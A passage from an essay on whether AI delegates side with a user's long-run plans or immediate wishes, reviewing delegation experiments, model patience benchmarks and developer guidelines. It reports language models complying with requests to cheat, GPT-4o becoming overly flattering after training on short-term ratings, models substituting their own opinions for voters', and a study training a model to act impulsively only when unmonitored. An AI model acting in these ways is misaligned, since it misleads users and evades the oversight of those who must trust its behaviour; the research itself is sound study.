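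In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both machine and human agents, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more. In a similar study about tax, participants asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. People thus seem to be somewhat less honest when they delegate at all, and much less honest when they delegate vaguely, but it seems to matter little whether the agent is a machine or a human.

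The human and AI agents differed far more in their behavior than the instructions they were given differed. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, although refusing cost them money. Three of the four language models, all released by the end of 2024, complied 98% of the time, and the fourth complied 79% of the time. Similarly, a friend who keeps someone's savings might object to a sudden request for the money, but a machine that merely follows instructions would not.

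The following table shows what differed between the groups in each comparison.

| Comparison | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| De Melo and colleagues: form against direct play | Deciding in advance, for all cases | 46% accepted an unfair offer, against 60% |
| De Melo and colleagues: programmed agent against form | The machine | 45% against 46% |
| Köbis and colleagues: rules against own reports | Deciding in advance and the machine | About 75% honest, against 95% |
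| Köbis and colleagues: dial against rules | How vague the instruction was | About 15% honest, against 75% |
| Köbis and colleagues: machine against human agent, die rolls | The machine | No clear difference in requests |
| Li and colleagues: AI against human adviser, after the same wait | The machine | More people took $30 now |

Vague instructions could make an AI's choices for a person either more or less patient. "Use my money so that I enjoy life" would let a person have the AI spend her savings without saying so. "Do what is best for me in the long run" is just as vague, but someone planning ahead would write it.

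### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have measured how patient people are when they instruct an AI about their own rewards. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists cooperation and honesty among the open questions about delegating to AI, but not patience. In *EconEvals* (2025), language models choose between money now and money later for a user, but no human instructs them.

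*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) has the closest design. Participants chose between lotteries and then described their preferences in writing to an AI agent, which chose between lotteries for them. A random draw decided which set of choices would determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write carefully. However, the study is about risk, and participants answered questions about impatience only in a survey at the end.

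An experiment on patience could keep this arrangement but replace the lotteries with the kind of tedious work used in Kölle and Wenner's experiment. Four groups would make the same decisions. One would choose directly, one would fill in a form covering every case, one would instruct a human assistant, and one would instruct an AI. Comparing the form with direct choice would show the effect of making a rule, comparing the human assistant with the form the effect of delegating, and comparing the AI with the human assistant the effect of delegating to an AI rather than a person.

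Half of each group should decide a week before the first work is due, and half on the day itself. The timing matters because the explanations make different predictions about it:

| If instructing an AI... | On the day, compared with choosing directly | A week ahead, compared with choosing directly |
|---|---|---|
| has no effect beyond the timing of the decision | Equally patient | Equally patient |
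| weakens temptation | More patient | Equally patient |
| makes delays feel longer | Less patient | Less patient |
| lets people indulge without guilt | Less patient | Equally patient |

The researchers would have to record what participants asked for as well as what the AI did, or they would confuse the user's patience with the system's. The simplest solution is to have both assistants follow exact rules and to study free-form instructions separately. Both assistants should also respond equally quickly, and the researchers should give every delay as a calendar date, since Li and colleagues found that the effect of an AI adviser depends on its response speed and on how delays are expressed. A separate group could receive the delays in weeks to test whether their finding extends to delegation.

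If half the people who choose directly put off the work, and 40% of those who instruct an AI do, the researchers would need about 385 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. To test whether the AI's effect on the day differs from its effect a week ahead by the same ten percentage points, they would need about 770 people in each of the four groups.

Finally, everyone who decided a week ahead should get an unexpected chance to change the decision when the work is due. If people who instructed an AI keep their original plans more often than people who filled in the form, then delegating helps people stick to a plan, even if it didn't affect what they planned.

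## Does an AI delegate side with the planner by its nature?

One could argue that AI delegates side with the planner by their nature. A person takes the $30 because it tempts her, but the money can't tempt an AI that will never have it. The AI also gains nothing when she naps instead of exercising. People can instruct an AI well in advance, while they are still choosing as planners. And the companies that build these systems tell them to care about users' long-term interests.

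Two published documents support the last point. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues ask Claude to care about a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as what she wants right now. OpenAI introduced the current version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from that version saying that users may realise on reflection, for instance, that "a choice that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments".

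All of this is at least partly true, but it does not make an AI system the planner's ally.

### Choosing without temptation

If the $30 cannot tempt the system, one cause of impatience is gone. But the system still has to base its choice on somebody's wishes, and its user has two conflicting sets. If its developer has trained it to predict what she would pick on the day, it will take the $30 for her even though it isn't tempted.

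An AI delegate can mirror its user by choosing what she would choose, or act as a trustee by choosing what seems best for her. Mirroring doesn't settle the conflict between planner and doer, because the woman with β = 0.6 would choose the $35 if asked a year ahead but the $30 if asked on the day. A trustee might side with neither. The man with β = 1 and δ = 0.8 wants the $30 whenever anyone asks him, so a trustee that makes him wait for the $35 overrules both his plans and his immediate wishes.

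Like an AI delegate, people who choose for others are not directly tempted by the reward, yet they do not reliably choose patiently. The altruists in Rau's study were more impatient for others than for themselves, while the choice architects in Cologne imposed their own ideals of patience.

A language model could also reproduce impatience without feeling it, because it is trained on human writing, which contains many impatient choices and excuses for them. That training is also why Askell and colleagues expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. Experiments are needed to show how patiently models actually choose.

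### Weighing the planner against the doer

A small model shows what it would take for a delegate to side with the planner. Suppose it gives weight w to the planner's valuation of each option and 1 − w to the doer's. The planner counts a dollar equally whenever it arrives, so she gains 5 if the delegate waits for the $35. To the doer, with β = 0.6, the $35 is worth only 21, so she loses 9 by giving up the $30. The delegate waits only if

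5w > 9(1 − w)

which means that w must be above 9/14, or about 0.64. A delegate that weighed planner and doer equally would take the $30.

The same calculation works for any smaller payment S today and larger payment L later. The delegate's valuation of waiting, compared with taking S, is

w(L − S) + (1 − w)(βL − S) = [w + (1 − w)β]L − S

The delegate therefore acts like a person whose β is w + (1 − w)β. With equal weights, the woman's β of 0.6 becomes 0.8. The $35 is then worth $28, still less than the $30. Giving the planner some weight makes the delegate less present-biased than its user, but the bias disappears only if the planner gets all the weight.

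How much weight the planner needs depends on the offer:

| Later payment, instead of $30 today | Planner's gain from waiting | Doer's loss from waiting | Delegate waits if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 | 2 | 10.8 | 0.84 |
| $35 | 5 | 9 | 0.64 |
| $40 | 10 | 6 | 0.38 |
| $45 | 15 | 3 | 0.17 |

A delegate with equal weights would wait for $40 but not for $35, so one patient choice is weak evidence of whose side it is on. Even a long series of such choices could mislead an observer, because a delegate that gives equal weights for a woman with β = 0.6 chooses exactly like one that mirrors a woman with β = 0.8. A delegate that seems to protect the first woman's plans may only have underestimated her present bias.

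The threshold of 0.64 also depends on an assumption about how to compare planner and doer. When the woman decides a year ahead, she applies her β to both payments and compares 18 with 21. On that scale the planner gains only 3, so w must be above 0.75. Her choices show which option she prefers at each time, but not how much a gain to the planner should count against a loss to the doer, so a developer can't work out the right w from them, however much data there is. The developer sets the weight, knowingly or not, through the system's training, the instructions it follows and the product around it.

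### Instructions in advance and on the day

A delegate that simply obeys serves the planner or the doer depending on when the woman instructs it. If she tells it in January to take the later of two payments due next January, it carries out the planner's choice, as if w were 1. If she waits until the money is due and asks for the $30, it carries out the doer's choice, as if w were 0.

The doer's instruction usually comes after the planner's. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models that a later instruction replaces an earlier one from a source with the same authority. Mowshowitz considers this part of the document, the chain of command, fundamentally unchanged in the current version. If the woman tells her delegate to wait and then changes her mind on payday, the delegate should therefore give her the $30. She is then like the student who can overrule her flatmate,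 which makes the flatmate no use to the planner.

There are ways around this. Under the chain of command, an app developer's instructions outrank those of the app's users. A company could build a savings app that delays any change of plan by a week, and a user who installed it in January could not talk the model out of that rule on payday. Or the delegate could move money in January into an account that charges a penalty for withdrawals. In both cases the woman gets a real commitment from the app's rules or the bank's terms, and a simple program could provide it as well as an advanced AI could.

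Advance instructions can also be present-biased. A man who tells his AI on Friday to stop ordering takeaways starting on Monday is planning ahead, but he still keeps his takeaways for the weekend. If he gives the same instruction every Friday, an obedient AI will help him put off the change indefinitely.

Many requests, such as "order me dinner", don't make clear what the user wants, so the system has to rely on what it knows about her. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the current Model Spec has a new part on how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. But such a record may contain fifty Friday takeaways and a single message about wanting to cook more. A system that treats the most frequent choice as the real preference will side with the doer, because people act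 more often than they announce plans. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the guidance, models should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. This protects what she specifically asks for, but the system must still decide how much weight to give one stated plan against fifty takeaways.

### What developers ask for

Both developers combine concern for the long term with respect for the user's own decisions. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life, in the same list that mentions long-term flourishing. Claude may voice concerns about a request but should generally still do the task the way she wants. They also warn against paternalism and suggest that it is fine for someone to depend on Claude if she would endorse that dependence on reflection.

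In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in situations they did not foresee, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is a user who wants to send an angry email. The model can point out that she might regret it later and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually think as a decision she has already made.

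In the $30 case, this means the delegate may remind the woman on payday that she had planned to wait. If she still wants the $30, she gets it, so the doer makes the decision even though the planner can influence the advice.

A reminder helps someone who has forgotten her plan or is unsure about it, but it has no effect in the β-δ model, because the woman already knows about the $35 and still values it at only 21. The delegate has more room to favour the planner when the instruction is open, such as "do whatever is best with this money". In practice, then, developers want w to be close to 0 after a clear and considered request, and higher when the user leaves the choice to the system.

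These documents describe intentions, and models do not always follow them. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. OpenAI writes in the current Model Spec that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" it, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). OpenAI has also released tests, called Model Spec Evals, that measure how well models follow the document.

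More importantly, a company that tells its models to consider the long term has made a design decision. Another company could tell its models to do whatever the user wants right now, and those models would be no more tempted by the $30 than Claude or GPT.

### Ratings given on the spot

Training can also pull a model towards the doer against its developer's wishes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it about a week later because the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable". According to the company's explanation, reported by The Verge, the update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. OpenAI teaches its models to apply the Model Spec partly with signals from users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it wrote that with this update "we focused too much on short-term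 feedback".

Flattery, like the $30, offers an immediate reward. Someone who shows a chatbot a bad business plan enjoys praise right away, while honest criticism is unpleasant now but saves her money later. She rates the answer within seconds of reading it and has no way to rate it again when the business fails a year later. A model that learns from these ratings therefore learns what pleases the doer.

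The weighting model can show how much the timing of the ratings matters. Suppose a delegate makes the woman wait for the $35, and she rates this in proportion to what she gains or loses. On payday she rates it −9. Four weeks later, when the $35 arrives, she rates it +5. If a share q of all ratings come on payday and the rest come later, the average is

5(1 − q) − 9q = 5 − 14q

This is positive only if q is below 5/14, or about 36%. If more than 36% of the ratings come on payday, training for the highest average rating will teach the system to take the $30. The developer has in effect set w to 1 − q without deciding how much the planner should count. If users can only press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the ratings don't reflect the size of each gain or loss, and the limit rises to 50%. In a chat window, though, users give nearly all ratings immediately.

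The GPT-4o episode concerned the tone of answers, not decisions about anyone's money, so it is only indirect evidence about AI delegates. It shows that a developer can unintentionally produce a model that pleases people in the moment, and can also notice and reverse this. OpenAI was still working on the problem eighteen months later. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the company's release notes, which describe an October 2026 change to reduce overly flattering language in GPT-6 for users on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans.

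A developer could rely less on immediate ratings by asking users a month later whether they were glad they waited. But late ratings can be biased too, because by then the woman has her $35 and may have forgotten how much she wanted the $30.

Business incentives can favor the short term, as immediate ratings do. If a company earns money for every minute people use its product, it profits from whatever keeps them there tonight. Askell and colleagues write that media and apps built to hold attention can fail to serve their users' long-term interests, and that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to be like this. The company wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because Claude does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

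An annual subscription might give a company a better incentive, because a customer deciding whether to renew can look back over the whole year. Laibson's strict employers similarly benefit from satisfied former employees, but they can be strict because workers cannot easily quit on a hard day. A user whose delegate refuses to give her the $30 can open a rival's app within a minute. A strict delegate may therefore lose users to competitors, even if those users would have thanked it a month later.

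### Does the planner have authority over the doer?

Some economists doubt that anyone should automatically side with the planner. Whitman's *Against the New Paternalism* (2006) responded to other economists who favoured taxes on cigarettes and unhealthy food. They argued that someone who eats a Twinkie, a packaged cake, harms her future self much as a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, and that a tax could correct both harms.

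Whitman accepts for the sake of argument that a person consists of a present self and a future self, and replies with the economist Ronald Coase's idea that preventing harm to one party harms the other. Planes disturb people who live near an airport, but banning the flights would harm the airport and its passengers. Similarly, eating a Twinkie harms the future self and forbidding it harms the present self, so the conflict alone doesn't show which harm is worse.

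A reversal of preferences also doesn't show which preference to correct. If a woman prefers $35 to $30 when both payments are a year away, but prefers the $30 on the day, holding her to either choice both times would make her consistent. Whitman also points to misers and workaholics, whose future-oriented selves seem to win too often. A delegate that gave the planner all the weight would make such people worse.

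People also make bargains with themselves. Whitman's examples include a gambler who sets aside a fixed sum for gambling. The fund limits his losses and lets him enjoy the game without worrying about the rest of his money. Some people commit themselves to indulgence, for instance by choosing a luxury over cash as a lottery prize. A delegate that moved the gambler's fund into his pension would look patient, but it would break an agreement the planner had made.

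Even mild outside pressure can upset these bargains. In Whitman's example, a Twinkie gives the present self $5 worth of pleasure and does $4 worth of harm later, so it is worth eating. The future self would offer up to $4 worth of other treats to prevent it, but the present self would refuse. If a $1.50 tax reduces the pleasure to $3.50, the present self accepts the offer and goes without a Twinkie that was worth eating. A delegate that nags a user who already restrains herself could have the same effect.

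Much of this argument is less convincing when the user has asked for the restraint. Whitman notes that people empty their pantries of tempting snacks and arrange automatic payments into savings. He also describes joining Weight Watchers as a way to get outside help in enforcing one's own resolutions, which a delegate could also provide. He mainly criticizes a government that imposes one tax on everybody and knows little about any of them. An AI delegate can apply different rules to different users and need not restrain those who never asked for it.

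But the request comes from the planner, and the doer, who will have to go without the $30, has not agreed to it. One answer is that the doer is outnumbered, since the woman prefers the $35 at every moment except payday. In the weighting model, counting two moments of planning and one of temptation gives a w of 2/3, just enough to make the delegate wait. But counting one of each gives a w of 1/2, and the delegate takes the $30. It is not obvious how many moments to count, and a count ignores how much is at stake in each.

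It is more useful to ask what the woman thinks of the restraint while it applies and afterwards. Shefrin and Thaler's restaurant-goer regards his own large order as a mistake, which gives a delegate a reason to hold him to the smaller one. Some of the lunch guests in Warsaw also seemed glad, or at least not resentful, that a stranger had removed a dish from their menu.

A delegate could collect this kind of evidence from its own user. It could ask her in January which later requests to refuse and which emergencies should count as exceptions. After each refusal, it could ask whether she was glad of it. If she often needed the money, or still resents the refusals a month later, the delegate should stop refusing.

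## Tests of language models that choose for users

Researchers have begun to test how language models choose for users or advise them. Few of these tests examine cases where a user's earlier plans conflict with what she wants when the time comes. Most measure something simpler, such as how much larger a later payment must be for a model to choose it over an earlier one on someone's behalf.

### $100 now or more later

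*EconEvals* contains the most direct test of patience. The prompt begins "You're making a choice for a user" and offers the user $100 immediately or a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The model chooses one and explains why. The researchers raised the later sum in small steps, from $100.10 to $105 for the one-month delay and from $111 to $250 for the five-year delay. They asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half of the trials.

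They then fitted an annual interest rate to each model's choices. A model with an implied rate of 5% would wait a year for anything above about $105 rather than take $100 now. The consistency score in the table is 1 if a single rate fits every choice.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | All delays | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 0.80 |
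| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 6.9% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 8.4% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 7.4% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.90 |
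| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 0.94 |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
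| Grok 3 Beta | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 0.88 |

Developers released these models between May 2024 and November 2025 and have since brought out newer ones.

All 16 were patient by human standards. For a one-month delay, they switched to the later payment once it reached between about $100.25 and $102. A person with the average β for money, 0.94, and no other impatience would want about $106.40, more than the test offered for that delay.

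This doesn't show that the models were protecting anyone's long-run plans. Most of the implied rates are close to ordinary interest rates, as we would expect if the models compared the later payment with what $100 could earn in the meantime, much as in the credit-card calculation. The prompt also contains nothing about the user's plans or temptations, so the model has no conflict to resolve.

The $100 is always immediate, so the test can't measure present bias directly. But in the β-δ model, present bias should raise the implied annual rate most for short delays, because β applies only once. Gemini 3 Pro's rate falls steeply, from 24.8% at one month to 9.0% at five years. However, its answers for one month and one year fit a β of about 0.99, which is very weak present bias. *EconEvals* suggests that the model may instead have been allowing for the trouble of waiting.

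Gemini 3 Pro's explanations support this. In one of the 20 repetitions, it chose $100 now over $105 in a month. It wrote that the user might have an emergency, that the payer might default, and that $5 was not worth keeping track of the payment for a month. Since it had no information about the user's finances, it described the immediate payment as "the most robust and defensive choice". Vlaev and colleagues explained in much the same way why students took early payments for strangers.

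A model's default patience matters less once the user has stated her own. In another experiment, the researchers told 15 of the models that the user wanted choices consistent with a particular annual rate, between 1% and 20%, and then offered sums just above and just below the point where such a user would switch. The models answered correctly 94% to 100% of the time. A model that follows a stated rate this closely would presumably also follow one that the user named on payday.

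The researchers also gave the user one of 36 names. The name hardly affected the implied rates of the six models they tested, though Gemini 3 Pro's answers differed with the gender the name suggested.

### Choosing for itself and for a user

*EconEvals* has no condition in which a model chooses for itself, so it can't show whether models choose differently for themselves and for others. Other researchers have measured models' patience without mentioning a user. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a 27-question test of patience designed for people. The models' discount rates, the k in Ziegler and Tunney's formula, were below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. A person choosing between $30 today and $35 in four weeks would take the $30 at a rate of 0.013, because the $35 would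 be worth about $25.70 today, but would wait at a rate of 0.005, because it would be worth about $30.70.

However, the models' patience changed when they reasoned in writing before answering. A model with 4 billion parameters became more present-biased, while one with 8 billion became more patient.

Some apparent patience may also be a failure to follow the question. The researchers offered the smaller model $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and set a deadline of one to five years. Only the $20,000 would meet the deadline, but the model chose the ten-year payment about half the time, apparently because of the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only commercial ones such as Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 answered correctly at least 95% of the time.

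In contrast to later results, language models were less patient than people in a 2024 study by Goli and Singh, cited in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026). The models and the questions have both changed since then, so it is hard to say which accounts for the difference.

The role a model plays can also affect how patiently it chooses. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to choose between small sums paid at different dates while acting as an AI, a human, a finance minister or someone living through a disaster. None of these roles involved choosing for a user. Two models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 mini, favoured later payments as an AI or a finance minister and earlier ones as someone in a disaster. Most of the others gave erratic answers or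 the same answer every time. GPT-4o became less patient when the prompt told it to be future-oriented.

For risk, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) does directly compare models' choices for themselves with their choices for a user. It tested nine models, most of them much newer than those in *EconEvals*. Each model chose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble worth ten tokens on average. The tokens went to the model itself, to a human or to another AI. Five of the nine models were more cautious for a human than for themselves. Claude Opus 5, for example, preferred the guaranteed payment from about 9.1 tokens when choosing for itself and from about 8.0 when choosing for a human. Kimi K3 had the largest gap, switching at 9.6 for itself and 7.8 for a human.

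The prompt told the models to estimate what the human would prefer, so these five seem to have predicted that the human would be cautious and chosen accordingly. De Oliveira and Jacobson's students similarly expected others to be impatient. A model that predicted a user would be impatient would take the $30 for her even if she wanted to wait.

The other four models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, made nearly the same choices for all three recipients. When Mikaelson and colleagues made each of the human's tokens worth $10, Claude Sonnet 5 became slightly more cautious on the human's behalf, but GPT-5.6 kept choosing whichever option had the higher average payoff. A model that treated delays the same way would wait for the larger sum whoever the user was.

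### A voter's wishes and a voter's interests

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared models acting as delegates, who mirror their voters, with models acting as trustees. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and the models voted on their behalf on fifteen policies. Ten were contested, such as a higher minimum wage, and five were policies on which experts largely agree, such as keeping fluoride in drinking water.

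To mirror a voter, a model predicted how that person would vote. As a trustee, it instead rated from 0 to 100 how good each outcome would be for the voter, and a formula turned the ratings into a vote. One formula combines a short-term and a long-term rating:

U = αu_short + (1 − α)u_long

The trustee votes yes if U is higher for yes than for no. The other formula uses ratings for six consecutive five-year periods:

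U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

In the first formula, a low α puts more weight on the long run. In the second, a high α does.

One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. Claude rated how she would fare with universal healthcare at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and without it at 75 and 50. Under the first formula, a yes vote scores 70 − 15α and a no vote scores 50 + 25α, so the trustee votes yes whenever α is below 0.5. Claude voted no when it mirrored her.

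Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy, without a voter. On contested policies, a trustee that gave heavy weight to the long run agreed with this default opinion more often than a mirroring model did:

| Model | Agreement with its default when mirroring | As a long-run trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
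| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

On the settled policies, trustees generally agreed more with experts. For instance, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, because its ratings changed with the wording of some policies.

Fulay and colleagues present this as a trade-off, in which a trustee makes better-informed decisions on settled issues but more biased ones on contested issues. Both results could arise if the trustee simply replaced the voter's opinion with its own. The models' default opinions on the settled policies almost always matched the experts' view, so such a trustee would agree more with experts on settled issues and more with the model's default opinions on contested ones. The choice architects in Cologne did something similar when they imposed their own ideals of patience.

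The change was largest for voters who already disagreed with the models. Votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles matched the default on contested policies 19% of the time when the models mirrored the voters and 62% when the models acted as long-run trustees. For Democratic profiles, the figure fell from 92% to 86%.

Much of this may have nothing to do with the long run. Another imaginary Republican, Margaret, is in poor health and supports her family. GPT-4o rated a government pension for everyone over 65 at 85 for her in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 without it, so the trustee votes yes whatever α is. The mirroring model predicted that she would vote no because she believes in self-reliance. That is a principle that conflicts with her material interests, not short-sightedness, and the trustee's ratings give it little weight. Switching from mirroring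 to long-run trusteeship therefore changes both what the model estimates and how much the future counts.

No real voters took part, so nobody could say whether a trustee had served them well. The models are also out of date, and a vote on immigration is very different from a choice about one's own money.

### When the user argues back

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tests something closer to the conflict between planner and doer. Its benchmark, GoalPref-Bench, contains 250 scenarios in which an immediate preference interferes with a long-term goal. In one, the user wants to avoid injury while training but prefers extreme challenges to a gradual increase in difficulty.

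Kelley and Riedl had one copy of the model Qwen3 235B defend the long-term goal while another played a user who argued against that goal for ten rounds. The instructions allowed the first copy to keep its position or reconsider. They estimated that its odds of siding with the immediate preference rose by about 40% with each round.

They also tested personalisation by giving the adviser, in some conversations, a description of the user's age, education, personality and similar traits. This made no detectable difference by itself. But when the simulated user also argued from personal experience based on those traits, the odds that the adviser would give way were about 4.6 times as high as with generic arguments.

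A delegate could therefore abandon the planner without being told to, because the doer keeps arguing. But changing one's advice is not always a mistake. If a user says she has quit three gradual training programmes out of boredom, a good trainer might well suggest something more exciting. GoalPref-Bench would still count this as siding with the preference against the goal. The simulated user also had instructions to keep objecting, whereas a real user might be persuaded, or might be grateful the next day that the adviser had stood firm.

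Kelley and Riedl tested nine models on other tasks, where personalisation had different effects. Another model compared pairs of answers, one written with a description of the user and one without. On requests for personal advice, the personalised answer was more comforting 66% of the time, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem only 27% of the time. In debates, it was more open to the user's opinion 70% of the time, especially when the description suggested someone who liked validation.

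Kelley and Riedl think the role explains the difference, because knowing more about a user helps an adviser challenge her but encourages a debating partner to agree with her. If they are right, an app that presents its AI as a coach may protect a user's plans better than one that presents it as a friend. However, their descriptions consisted of randomly chosen traits. A delegate that remembers what its user said in January has much more relevant information, and these experiments do not show how it would use that information.

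### Tests that assume the planner is right

GoalPref-Bench can measure how firmly a model sides with the planner, but it is built on the assumption that the model should. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They list "impulsivity" among five misaligned behaviours, alongside flattery and resisting shutdown, and define it as recommending a "quick fix" that is harmful in the long term.

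Kane and colleagues trained a small model to give impulsive advice when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. They were testing a method of detecting hidden behaviour by briefly retraining a small part of a model and seeing how quickly the behaviour emerges. The method worked where ten standard ways of provoking the behaviour had failed. The experiment shows that ordinary tests can miss a model's impulsive advice, but it is not evidence that models give such advice without special training.

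*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that promote users' well-being, lists less regret, progress towards goals and better self-regulation among desirable long-term outcomes.

Few people would object to these standards when a quick fix does more harm than good. They are harder to apply to the early $30, because some people plan to take it. A test that counted every early payment as impulsive would penalize a delegate for following such a plan.

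*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes an agent that can book 15-minute review sessions in the calendar of a user who keeps putting off language study. Participants in its survey judge whether the agent should ask the user first or book the session and then tell her. Either way, she can delete the session later, so the agent does not bind her to her plan.

### Measuring whose side a model is on

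A test that does not assume the planner is right would tell the model about both the user's plans and her likely choice on the day. Suppose the prompt describes the woman with β = 0.6 and δ = 1, and the researchers vary the payment in four weeks while keeping the immediate one at $30. If the model starts to wait when the later payment reaches L, the weight it gives the planner in the previous section's model is

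w = (30/L − 0.6)/0.4

A model that makes the same choices she makes on the day waits only for $50 or more, so its w is 0. A model that gives the planner and the doer equal weight waits for $37.50 or more, and one that follows only the planner waits for anything over $30.

A model with its own fixed ideal of patience would also wait for anything over $30, so the researchers would need a second user. The man with β = 1 and δ = 0.8 would work, because he prefers $30 to $35 four weeks later, both in advance and on the day. Offered $30 today or $35 in four weeks, a model that follows each user's plans waits for the woman and takes the $30 for the man. One that copies their choices on the day takes the $30 for both, and one that applies its own ideal waits for both.

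## What users say they want and what they choose

Even a developer that could set the planner's weight w exactly would have to decide how high to set it, and could reasonably ask its users. Researchers have surveyed people, let them choose between AI systems, and studied how they react to products they already use. The results differ, and many have little to do with long-run plans.

### Surveys about handing tasks to AI

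In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person judged nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

Overall, 15% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16% were "none". People were most willing to hand over communication, such as translation, where 25% of answers favoured full automation. They were least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support, where 32% wanted no AI. They were divided on personal finance, the area closest to the $30 and $35, where 17% of answers favoured full automation and 19% wanted no AI.

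Some people wanted the AI to do the work but leave the decision to them. One wanted an AI to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and consider it a recurring preference, but only 8.8% of the written answers included an explicit request for a right to review, approve or override. In 66%, people asked the AI to help, suggest or explain, and they may or may not also have wanted a veto.

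Someone who says she wants to check an appointment made by an AI is probably worried that it will pick the wrong day. We can't infer much from her answer about whether she would want the AI to hold her to a savings plan. If she had to approve its choices there too, it would be as useless against temptation as the flatmate whom the student could overrule.

Wheeler and colleagues asked how much the results of a task affected a person's "long-term well-being or identity", but they did not ask directly about conflicts between long-run plans and present wishes. After adjusting for trust in the AI and other factors, they found that the answers did not predict how much of the task people would hand over. In any case, the question measures how much a task matters, and a person can care a lot about her savings without wanting an AI to guard them.

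In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers, each two to five sentences long, in which people from 75 countries described how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of answers, and no other value came up in more than a quarter. In 18%, people objected to an AI that influences its users, and some wrote that it should "leave the decision to the human". Only two answers fell into the category of self-discipline.

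This may not be evidence against trustees, because the category for influence also included political bias. Someone who doesn't want an AI to push a party's views may still be happy for it to remind her that she planned to wait for the $35. The question also didn't mention plans or temptations, and the average answer was only 40 words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the answers as "top of mind" and note that people may want things they didn't mention. So neither survey shows whether people would like an AI to side with their long-run plans.

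### Learning from choices or from instructions

An AI can learn what a user wants from what she has done or from what she tells it. *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the lottery experiment mentioned earlier, compares the two. Each of its 267 participants chose from 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's choices from 13 new pairs, once using only the earlier choices and once using only the instructions.

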